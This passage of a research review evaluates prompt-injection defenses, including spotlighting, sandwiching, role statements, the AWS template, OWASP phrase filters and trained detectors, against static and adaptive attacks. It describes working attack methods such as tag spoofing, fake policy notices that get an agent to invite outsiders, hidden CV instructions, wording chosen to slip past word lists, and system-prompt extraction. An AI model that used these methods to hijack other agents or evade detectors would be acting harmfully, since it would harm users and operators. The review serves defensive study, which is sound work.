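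By this formula, 15 tries at 1% would succeed 14% of the time, which is within the range that Jain and colleagues measured. But a control experiment on three scenarios suggests that their attackers learned from earlier tries rather than simply getting lucky. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's answers won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without that history won none of 36, with the same limit of 15 tries. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of the second group's 540 straight failures would be about 0.4%.

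Feedback seems to matter less when the attacker has few tries. In an experiment in *CoER* (2026), a model already trained to write injections had at most three tries per case. It succeeded in 38.75% of cases with feedback and 29.57% without.

The most extensive data on repeated tries come from jailbreaking. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), the study of random variations that OWASP cites, used 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them when asked once in plain wording. Random variations raised this to 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. With GPT-4o, 100 tries on each request cost only $9 in total and succeeded on half of the requests.

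The power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their results has the form

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within N tries, and a and b are constants that they estimated for each model. As N grows, the right side shrinks toward zero and the success rate approaches 100%, but each further gain takes many more tries than the last. The law was useful for forecasting. From the first 1,000 tries, the researchers predicted the success rates at the end of their much longer runs with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

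This curve rises much more slowly than the formula for independent tries predicts. If every request had been equally hard, a 41% success rate after 100 tries would have implied more than 99% after 1,000, but the rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still only 78% after 10,000. The requests evidently differed in difficulty, so attacks succeeded early on the easy ones and kept failing on the hard ones. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law and notes that averaging over targets with different success rates is known to produce curves of this kind.

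The 63% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any particular system. A detector that always gives the same text the same score will block the hundredth copy just as it blocked the first. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a figure for repeated tries is meaningful only if the tries are genuinely different. But an attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because the chance of success rises with each try.

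### Are these attackers realistic?

In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) built an automated attacker that gets 800 tries at a system and a score after each one. Few real attackers get this. Outside the laboratory, they write, an attacker rarely knows how the target is set up and risks getting caught with every failed attempt. They conclude that their success rates reflect conditions that favour the attacker and don't estimate the risk in actual use.

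Ma and colleagues call the study by Nasr and colleagues a valuable worst-case test, but object that people often helped produce the attacks, which makes the test hard to reproduce or run at scale. They also describe its attacker as having access to the model's weights. That is true of the gradient attack, but it was used against only one of the 12 defenses. Still, the attacks had other help that an outsider would probably lack. For example, the search attack used each detector's confidence score to measure whether a rewritten text was getting closer to passing.

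Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design and has enough computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the defense rather than the limits of one attacker. Encryption does rely on the computing power needed to break it, but the amount required is beyond current technology. A defense that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day offers no comparable protection.

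Their results also weaken the objection about the number of tries. In the scenarios where the search attack succeeded, the median number of queries it needed was far below 800, ranging from 13 to 110 depending on the model and the defense.

Ma and colleagues tested a less privileged attacker, one that didn't know which defense was in place or what the user would ask, had a small budget, and saw only how often an injection succeeded. They argue that a real attacker could often observe this much, since someone who redirects payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, five defenses had kept the static attack's success rate near zero, and this attacker succeeded more often against four of them. Against PIGuard, a detector, the success rate rose from 0% to 28%. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against the same detector paired with a different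 model. Differences in resources and feedback probably explain some of that gap, but even the weaker attacker showed that the static result of 0% was misleading.

An attacker might also practise elsewhere and approach the real target only once, which works better if they practise on the same model. Jain and colleagues replayed successful series of attacks and found that they worked again 67% of the time on the same model, but only 12% of the time on a different one. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) likewise found that attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. They consider the need to query the target model a meaningful barrier. An applicant who tests a CV at home would have to guess which model the employer uses, and would still lack the employer's prompt and filters.

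Adapting an attack takes less expertise than it once did. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers gave three defenses to AI coding assistants such as Claude Code. The assistants read the code, worked out each defense's hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. This method requires access to the defense's code, which is public for many research prototypes but not for most companies' own systems.

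The high success rates are good evidence that a determined attacker can get past these defenses, but they don't measure the share of real attacks that will succeed. Damianakis and Psounis sensibly suggest reporting the success rate for each number of attempts. An employer that accepts one CV per applicant could look at the rate for one attempt, while a company whose email assistant reads messages from anyone would need to look at the rate for many attempts.

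### When a defense survives

A defense can withstand an attacker who adapts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks, changing its strategy over hundreds of rounds. The attacker sooner or later got past the set-ups in which the model had to guard its own secrets. Only ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it held up, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. This success may not extend to other kinds of attack, because looking for a known secret in an answer is a much narrower task than recognizing any possible injection.

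Some newer studies test defenses against adaptive attacks. *AttriGuard* (March 2026) tests its defense against an attacker that has a description of the defense and 200 tries per case. But *PIDS-Bench* (September 2026), a benchmark for detectors, uses only attackers who receive no feedback and don't change their methods.

An attack may also fail because it is weak rather than because the defense is strong. *RAISED* (2026) trains models to resist injections and tests them against an existing adaptive attack. In most set-ups, the attack never got a partial success to build on, so it could not improve. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against static attacks.

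A model that resists every attempt by one attacker can still fail against a stronger one. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating agents attack Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios. When the agents ran on either of two older Gemini models, they succeeded in no scenarios within 150 queries. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 within 150 queries and in 34 within the full budget of 320. The researchers had switched off the defenses outside the model and used harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so these figures measure the model's own resistance, not a finished product's.

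## Do delimiters, role statements and repeated instructions hold?

Developers use delimiters, role statements and repeated instructions to show a model in words which part of its input to follow, as a parameterized query does in code. These measures take only a few lines in the prompt and work with any model, which probably explains why nearly every guide recommends at least one of them. They often reduce the success of fixed attacks, sometimes by a lot, but attackers who adapt usually get past them.

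### How the measures should work

The simplest delimiter for the recruiting assistant is a pair of tags around the CV, with a note that everything between them is data. A candidate who knows or guesses the tag can get around this by tag spoofing, which means closing the tag early and adding an instruction after it.

A random suffix, generated anew for each session, makes a tag hard to guess. Cui and colleagues call such tags "salted", after the random data that programs add to passwords before storing them. In practice, the model sometimes copied the suffix into the tags of its own answer. A user who saw it could then forge a tag, perhaps more convincingly than before, because the prompt instructed the model to obey whatever carried the suffix. Cui and colleagues therefore put all the instructions inside one tag that consists only of the random sequence. They report that the model then stopped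 revealing it.

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft, has three variants. Delimiting is the method just described, with or without a random marker. Datamarking spreads the marker throughout the text, for example by replacing every space with a caret, so a line of a CV reads "managed^a^team^of^twelve". The hidden line carries the same marks, which should signal at every word that the text belongs to a document. Encoding converts the entire document into a code such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The system prompt tells the model to decode the text and do its task without obeying any instructions in it.

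Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the document without changing the document itself. The recruiter's request to score the applicant then appears both before and after the CV, so the line hidden in the CV no longer comes last.

A role statement describes the model instead of the text. It might say that the model is a recruiting assistant, that it only assesses applicants, and that it must refuse any attempt to change this. OWASP's cheat sheet adds a rule never to follow instructions in user input. Developers hope that when an instruction hidden in the text conflicts with the developer's, the model will follow the developer's, but nothing outside the model enforces this.

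### The first spotlighting results

Hines and colleagues published their tests in March 2024 and ran them on three OpenAI models that are now several generations old. They generated 1,000 documents, each containing a variation of one simple attack that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. An attack succeeded only if the model gave the keyword instead of doing its task, so a proper summary that mentioned the keyword in passing counted as a failed attack.

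When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized these documents without any defense, between 50% and 60% of the attacks succeeded. Instructing the model not to follow instructions in the document made almost no difference. Adding delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the attack success rate was 8% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

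Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four ordinary language benchmarks. Encoding greatly reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance because the model made decoding mistakes, so the researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models of the time.

The spotlighting paper also warns about fixed markers. It says defenders must assume that the attacker has seen the entire system prompt. An attacker who knows the delimiter can type it, so the paper advises against using delimiters at all and includes them only for comparison. The plain XML tags that David C suggests are therefore a variant that the paper rejects.

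Fixed datamarking has a similar weakness, since an attack written without spaces would carry no marks. Hines and colleagues recommend choosing a new marker for every request and inserting it at random positions. An attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing a marker of k characters from a set of N, or 1 in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20.

The choice of encoding matters too. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original text. A candidate could write the hidden line in ROT13, and the employer's program would turn it back into plain English. Anyone can decode base64 as well, but it is much harder to write ordinary text that looks like an English command after base64 encoding.

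Hines and colleagues say they don't know why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, offers a partial explanation. The researchers inserted markers every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails, and warned the model about them in its system instructions. They found that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. If that is right, the markers work more by keeping the model from recognizing a familiar command than by teaching it where the text came from, and they would probably be less effective against an attack that doesn't depend on such phrases.

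Hines and colleagues compare their method, spotlighting, to the separate frequencies that early telephone networks used for control signals. The signals travelled down the same line as the conversation, and giving them their own frequencies kept voices from triggering them by accident. This worked until hackers learned to reproduce the tones and made long-distance calls for free. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel, which current language models don't have.

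### Adaptive attacks on spotlighting and sandwiching

Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and sandwiching on agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks. The benchmark's static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search attack, in which a program keeps rewriting the injected text, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Participants in their contest produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

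The results for individual models are more complicated than these totals. Each cell below gives the share of scenarios in which the static attack succeeded, then the share in which the search attack did.

| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
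| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

The 1% figure comes from Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections. Even without spotlighting, the static attack succeeded against it only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the static attack's success rate by only two percentage points. Most of the apparent protection in the static test therefore came from the model rather than the prompt.

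The exception is GPT-5 Mini, on which Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that prompting defenses add no robustness. The difference may partly be luck, since they ran the search once per scenario and report that runs vary a lot. They also believe that a larger search budget would raise the success rate. Even so, a developer using this model would have some reason to add the markers, if a defense that fails in almost half the scenarios is still useful to them.

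Spotlighting can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B, the agent completed 39% of the benchmark's tasks, down from 57% without the defense. The other three models lost at most about five percentage points with either defense, and some did slightly better.

The contest totals of 265 and 178 are counts. The success rate per submission is more informative because it can be compared with the rate for the same scenario without the defense, which the contest also ran. With spotlighting, the rate was higher on four of the six models, rising for example from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and much lower on Grok 4, where it fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. With sandwiching, it rose on three models, fell on two and stayed the same on one. People put varying effort into different scenarios, so these results don't prove that the markers help attackers, but they also show no consistent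 benefit.

Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as marking the trusted text with special delimiters, whereas Hines and colleagues mark the untrusted text. Either way, the description fits delimiting, the variant that Hines and colleagues advised against. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about datamarking with random markers, or about encoding on a model that decodes well.

Nasr and colleagues also attacked RPO, a jailbreak defense in which a program, rather than a person, searches for the most protective wording. Their attacks succeeded 96% or 98% of the time, depending on the method. Better wording of the same kind therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

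### When the attack poses as part of the task

Sandwiching is based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's request, but many successful attacks don't. Nasr and colleagues found one that used a fake notice about access policy. According to the notice, a channel required a one-time validation, which the agent had to complete before it could proceed with the user's request. The listed steps included inviting an outsider to the company's Slack workspace.

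An agent that believes the notice sees no conflict between it and the user's task, so it invites the outsider and then does what the user asked. Repeating the task after the notice doesn't help, because the attack doesn't depend on the agent abandoning it.

A candidate could do the same to the recruiting assistant. The hidden text could state that company procedure requires the assistant to record a pre-approval before scoring any applicant, rather than telling it to ignore its instructions. A reminder to score the applicant doesn't conflict with this, and neither does a role statement, since recording approvals fits the role of a recruiting assistant. The attack can also work inside the delimiters if the model treats the passage as information about how to do its job.

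*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed attacks by planting instructions in the files, program output and other material that agents read while doing technical work on a computer, such as fixing code or installing software. GPT-5 followed the injected instruction in 26.3% of runs and completed the user's task in 94.3% of all the attacked runs. The researchers' reading of its actions suggests that it often took the injected steps for prerequisites and carried them out alongside the requested work. A user who checks only whether the task was completed would not notice the attack.

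Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded against the prompting defenses and the kinds that succeeded without them. Attackers didn't need a special trick to get past a marker or a repeated task. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that role markers affected the models less than how the text sounded.

### The AWS template

The guide by Cui and colleagues includes a complete template for developers to copy. It belongs to an assistant that answers questions about three companies, using their public financial documents. Such assistants rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and inserts the passages it finds into the prompt. The template arranges the prompt in this order:

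1. An opening tag that consists of the random sequence.
2. The model's role as a financial analyst, and the topics it may discuss.
3. The retrieved documents.
4. Rules for quoting the documents and answering.
5. The conversation so far.
6. Checks for attacks.
7. The closing tag with the random sequence.
8. The user's question.

The checks tell the model to reply "Prompt Attack Detected" if the question contains harmful content, asks for a different persona, tries to reveal or change the instructions, or includes instructions outside the random tag. This makes sense against an attacker who types into the question box, because the question comes after the closing tag.

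An injection in a document avoids these checks because they apply only to the question, and because the documents in step 3 lie between the opening and closing tags. If an employer adapted the template for recruitment, the CV would go there. The recruiter's innocent question would pass every check, while the CV's hidden line would sit in the section that, according to the guide, holds the only instructions the model should consider. The candidate wouldn't have to guess the random sequence, since the employer's program would already have placed the CV inside the genuine tags.

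The conversation history in step 5 has the same problem. A user's message starts outside the trusted section, but the template moves it inside for the next turn.

In a recruiting assistant, the checks also have the same flaw as OWASP's rule against following instructions in user input. A model that applied them literally would report the recruiter as an attacker for asking it to score an applicant. This would happen less often in AWS's own application, where people mostly ask questions about companies.

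Developers could fix the main flaw by moving the documents and the history outside the random tag and extending the checks to cover them. They would then have an ordinary delimiter with a hard-to-guess name, which is better than the published version but still vulnerable to an attack written to look like part of the task. They should also fix the markup, where one block of instructions ends with a second opening tag instead of a closing tag.

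Cui and colleagues tested the template on Anthropic's Claude against a plain version without the added protections. They asked questions based on 11 known types of attack, such as asking for a new persona, requesting the prompt, mixing languages, and writing the request in base64. The template gained a point for each response they wanted and lost a point each time the defense failed. Ambiguous responses did not change the score.

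Such a tally is hard to interpret as a measure of security. A template that blocks seven attacks and fails against three scores 4, but so does one that blocks four and gives ambiguous answers to the rest, which may have let no attacks through. The protections were also developed against the same list of attacks used in the test, so the results show little about attacks that aren't on it. The attacks were all in the questions, so the test did not measure what happens when an attack is in a document.

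According to the guide, "Simple instructions alone addressed very few attacks in our benchmark". Telling the model to follow only the instructions inside the wrapper was not enough, so Cui and colleagues had to add descriptions of specific attack patterns. These descriptions make the defense more like a block list written in prose, though a model can probably recognize some rewordings that a simple text filter would miss.

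When the template asked the model to write out its thinking before answering, the model's answers became more accurate, but the number of vulnerabilities rose sharply. This happened because the model sometimes worked through malicious instructions in detail in that thinking and then followed them. The fixed reply about a detected attack gave the model a way to stop early.

### Role statements

A role statement is the first measure on OWASP's 2025 list, but no 2026 study seems to have tested one by itself against instructions hidden in documents. The available evidence concerns related wording or attackers who prompt the model directly.

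The oldest evidence here comes from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can make by writing a system prompt and uploading files. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) attacked 216 of them, trying up to three times on each. They extracted the system prompt from 210 (97.2%) and obtained uploaded files from all 24 GPTs tested for file leakage. Some of the extracted prompts contained an explicit instruction not to share them. However, one GPT responded to the attack by asking for a valid description of a social media post, which is how a strict role statement should work.

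The researchers then looked more closely at two defensive prompts, a popular one that tells a GPT to keep its system prompt secret and a similar one they wrote to protect an uploaded file. They tried each prompt on a GPT with a code interpreter, which runs programs, and on one without it. Four of the researchers, all experienced in attacking language models, got ten tries at each of the four set-ups.

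Yu and colleagues report that experts got past the defensive prompts in all cases within ten tries. At least one expert succeeded against every set-up, but three of the four failed to extract the system prompt from the GPT that had no code interpreter, and the fourth needed nine tries. The experts succeeded in all 12 other combinations of expert and set-up. The defensive prompt evidently made the attack harder in that one situation, although a single successful extraction is enough to expose a secret.

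*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a newer study, tested how long such wording lasts against an automated attacker. The attacker made ten attempts per round to extract secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's safety filters switched off. Rules telling the model never to reveal credentials failed in round 49, delimiters around the user's input in round 84, and labels giving the system prompt the highest priority in round 247. Sandwiching lasted longest, until round 277, though in this study the term meant placing security rules, not the user's task, at both ends of the prompt.

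The order could be partly due to chance, because the study reports only one long campaign for each of these defenses. The way they failed is more instructive. For many rounds the attacker got nothing or a few harmless phrases, then extracted nearly everything in a single round. A developer who stopped testing after 20 rounds would have seen a small leak at worst. In the breakthroughs the paper describes, the attacker asked for help with a plausible programming job that needed the system prompt as material, so here too the attack looked like legitimate work. Swept AI, which did the study with the University of Michigan, sells tools for verifying such defenses and has an interest in concluding that they need verifying, but the results agree with those of Nasr and colleagues.

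The closest thing to a measurement of role wording against hidden instructions comes from Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*. They tested six prompt templates on four text-processing tasks and six open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The first template is a plain prompt, and the others add "role separation", delimiters, output anchors, sandwiching and an explicit safety declaration. "Role separation" may not match OWASP's role statement exactly, so the comparison is only approximate.

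Averaged over the four tasks, role separation lowered estimated robustness on four models and left it unchanged on the other two. When Qwen3-8B classified texts as positive or negative, 36% of 500 attacks succeeded against the plain prompt, 53% against the template with role separation, 9% against the one with delimiters, and none against the one with sandwiching. Across most combinations of model and task, the two strongest templates, with sandwiching and safety declarations, had attack success rates 30 to 70 percentage points below the plain prompt's.

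Most of these attacks did not adapt to the defense. Qin and colleagues also ran attacks on Qwen3-8B that were optimized using the model's internal data, but only against the template with output anchors. Success rose from 10% to between 90% and 100% without the detector that the paper proposes. They did not run optimized attacks against the two strongest templates, so those templates' good results may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

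### How much good wording can achieve

Nguyen and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for careful wording. They compared defenses on 20 fixed attacks and up to 10 tasks, chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them. Explicit instructions against following injected text reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Delimiters that labelled each piece of outside material by its source reduced the average by 32.5 percentage points, to about 26%, and lowered the rate on all five models.

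These reductions are large, whereas the warning that Hines and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no effect. Differences in the models, attacks and wording could all contribute to the gap. The researchers who found the large reductions caution against applying them to their whole benchmark, where attacks succeeded only 19.6% of the time without any defense.

The effect on ordinary tasks varied widely by model. The explicit instructions raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed under attack by 42.4 percentage points, presumably because it was no longer working on the attacker's tasks. For Gemma 3 12B, they lowered the share by 16.9 points. Delimiters lowered task completion by 18.3 points for the same Gemma model and by 3.6 points for GPT-4o mini. A developer therefore needs to test the wording on the chosen model, with real tasks as well as attacks.

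An attacker who expects the warning can partly undo its effect. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) examines models that put into words the verified result of a solver, a program for checking logical formulas. A system prompt that declared the formula and its notes untrusted cut the injection success rate by 47 percentage points, from 61% to 14%. The researchers then wrote two injections to get around this defense. One claimed more authority and had little effect. The other was written to supersede the new rules, and against it the prompt cut the success rate by only 21 points. Both were templates written in advance, so an attacker who kept refining them might do better.

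Repeated attempts also reduce the benefit of explicit instructions. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 14.3% attack success rate with these instructions. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with almost 100% without the instructions.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a protective instruction barely helped. The study measured how often a very small open model, with 1.5 billion parameters, obeyed different families of injected commands, then used those rates to simulate an attacker with ten attempts. Adding a protective instruction to the prompt lowered the attacker's success rate from 99.8% to 99.5%. Larger models usually follow such instructions better, and the measured rates were rough, with only 24 samples for each combination of attack family and prompt. The wording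 of the attack also affected the results noticeably. A command presented as a requirement of the document's owner worked in 50% of samples, compared with 4% for an urgent system notice that asked the model to keep quiet about it.

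## Do sanitization, injection detectors and content moderation hold?

Filters are meant to delete the hidden line in the CV, or reject the whole CV, before the model reads it, whereas careful wording leaves the line in place and instructs the model to disregard it. The simplest filters search for known phrases. Injection detectors use a trained classifier, and content moderation checks for harmful subject matter. All three can stop some crude attacks, but attackers who adapt usually get past the detectors, and many filters block a lot of harmless text.

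### Pattern matching and sanitization

The sample filter in OWASP's cheat sheet first searches for four phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, allowing for small variations. It then compares every word in the text with six listed words: ignore, bypass, override, reveal, delete and system. OWASP added this second check to catch scrambled spellings, which a model can often still read. A word matches if it has the same first and last letters as a listed word and the same letters in between, in any order.

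A correctly spelled word also meets these conditions, because the code doesn't check whether the letters are out of order. The filter therefore rejects any text that contains one of the six words, such as a customer's question "How do I delete my account?" or a CV that mentions a "payroll system". A CV that mentions "payroll systems" gets through because the plural is one letter longer.

Attackers can easily avoid the listed words and phrases. For example, they can use a hidden line to politely ask the assistant to disregard its earlier guidance and recommend the candidate. That line contains none of the listed words or phrases, so it passes both checks.

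OWASP also supplies 14 test attacks and a function that scores the filter. Tracing the code by hand shows that the filter blocks eight of them. It misses these six:

- a question about the model's exact instructions
- a request to act without restrictions
- a command in base64
- a misspelled command with an extra letter
- a command with spaces between all the letters
- an image link that would send data to an attacker

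The score is the share of attacks that produce a reply containing the words "cannot process". The test includes no harmless messages, so a filter that refuses everything scores 100%. A developer could raise the score by adding common words to the list, and the test would not measure how many customers the filter turns away.

The sample code also sanitizes text by replacing the four phrases with a placeholder, but only after the filter has accepted the text, so there is rarely anything left to replace. Another step shortens any run of four or more identical characters to one, so a budget of 50000 becomes 50 and an honest applicant could lose points.

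Better patterns would fix these mistakes but would still catch only attacks that resemble known ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports tests of the prompt-shield filter on three collections, totaling more than 8,000 attacks, that its developers had not used to design it. On all three, pattern matching caught at most about 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections.

In its guidance for agents, AWS still recommends sanitizing and normalizing user input in application code. Normalizing converts unusual characters and spacing to a standard form, which makes disguised text easier for other filters to parse. For CVs, a program could also delete any text a human reader couldn't see. That would remove a line of white text on a white page whatever it said, but an applicant could put the same instruction in visible small print. Someone attacking an email assistant may not need to hide the instruction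 at all, because the assistant often reads a message before the user does.

### How injection detectors learn

An injection detector replaces the list of phrases with a classifier, usually a small language model. Developers typically take a pretrained model, add an output that gives a score between 0 and 1, and train it on texts labelled as harmless or as injections. The application runs each new text through the detector and rejects it if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5. Unlike a list of phrases, the classifier can recognize some rewordings of the attacks it was trained on.

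Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless text, so detectors can be compared fairly only at the same false alarm rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares 15 open detectors this way on the text that agents actually read, such as search results and booking records. The text comes from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a model or any attacks, so all the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled every result that changed as an injection.

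The table shows six of the detectors. The first column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo results that each flagged at its default threshold. The other columns give the share of attacks each caught when Liu set the threshold to allow 1% false positives. BIPIA is an older collection of attacks planted in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
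|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI (version 2) | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A developer who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught almost none of the AgentDojo attacks. At its default threshold, it also flagged so many harmless results that it would have stopped 60% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker involved. For example, it rejected a short message confirming that a password had been updated.

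Liu found a likely reason in the training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, though not the particular attacks in Liu's test. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, never inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool results containing attacks from its training data and 56% of those containing other attacks, so training on the attacks as short prompts didn't help. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text that looked like tool results, did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no copies of the test attacks in its training sources that could be checked.

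A detector evidently learns to recognize contaminated text in a certain format, and this ability transfers poorly to other formats. None of these benchmarks consists of CVs, so an employer would have to test a detector on the job applications it receives.

Detectors also miss some kinds of attack more than others. PIGuard caught 93% of the BIPIA attacks that asked for a harmless but unrelated task, but no other method that Liu compared caught more than 39%. The line hidden in the CV is a different kind of attack, because it changes how the assistant does the task it was given. Sheltron, a small detector, caught 87% of such attacks. A general model with 7 billion parameters caught 1% when it was shown the user's request and asked whether the text requested anything else. It may have failed because Liu's question was mainly about actions.

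How well a model detects injections depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares four versions of a detector prompt. The share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. Developers who follow AWS and IBM's advice to have a model check for injections could therefore end up with a filter that misses most of them or one that flags a lot of harmless text.

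### Adaptive attacks on detectors

Liu used only fixed attacks and warns that an attacker who adapts would lower all the detection rates. Nasr and colleagues had already tested adaptive attacks on four detectors. Three are small open classifiers, from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and the team behind PIGuard. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is a commercial product whose design is secret. The table gives the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also includes MELON, which compares two runs of the agent instead of classifying text. The attack columns show the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded.

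| Defense | Static attack | Search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the static attack. PIGuard stopped it completely and resisted the search attack best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Liu's results suggest why, since a detector that rejects almost a third of harmless tool results will also stop many attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their remaining robustness if they were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

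The results also depend on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios both without a defense and with PromptGuard, but in 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard.

Many of the successful injections don't look like attacks. One that got past Protect AI's detector was written as a company policy note requiring anyone who reschedules a meeting to log the change by deleting a temporary file. Such notes are common in offices. Recognizing this one as an attack would require knowing that the company has no such policy, and the detector's only input is the text.

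Contest participants worked without the confidence scores that guided the search attack, but still produced 123 successful injections in the strictest setting and hundreds across all the detectors.

The contest also gives little reason to think that the detectors slowed attackers down. The success rate per submission was higher with PromptGuard than without it on five of the six model configurations. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without. With Protect AI's detector, the rate was higher on four configurations, and on the other two it was zero with or without the detector. The detectors probably didn't help the attackers, but any protection they gave was too weak to show up in these rates.

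### Data Sentinel and MELON

Data Sentinel and MELON try to detect an injection by its effect on a model. Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. An injection in that text should keep the model from repeating the word, in which case the application rejects the text. The developers trained this model to be especially sensitive to injections and reported that it missed almost none.

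Nasr and colleagues evaded the detector in every case. In their test, an application used a model either to judge whether a text was positive or negative or to sort spam from normal messages, and the attacker tried to make it do the other task. The model performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. This figure isn't comparable with the success rates in the table because it measures how well the model did the wrong task. One successful text presented the new task as a clarification and kept the original one as a secondary consideration, so the detector model still returned its secret word.

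The attack program made almost no progress until partway through its training, so a short test would again have missed the weakness. It then found a few texts that partly worked and rapidly improved them.

A more basic problem with Data Sentinel is that its secret-word test only works with a model that is easy to hijack. Qin and colleagues tried the test on six open models. On Gemma 2 2B, which is easy to hijack, it ranked contaminated texts above clean ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. On three Qwen3 models it scored 0.5, no better than chance, because they resisted the injections and repeated the secret word whether or not the text was contaminated. The test therefore measures how easily a model is hijacked, which may be why Data Sentinel's developers specially trained a vulnerable one.

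The search attack also succeeded against MELON, especially once the attacker knew how it worked, but MELON did better than the classifiers against human attackers. Participants produced 69 successful injections, but the success rate per submission fell on five of the six model configurations. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. MELON may be a real obstacle for attackers who don't know it is there, but it requires a second run and reduces the number of completed tasks.

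### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a company's email assistant reads a million messages, and 100 of them contain an injection. A detector that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

In general, if a is the share of messages that contain an attack, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

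da / (da + f(1 − a)).

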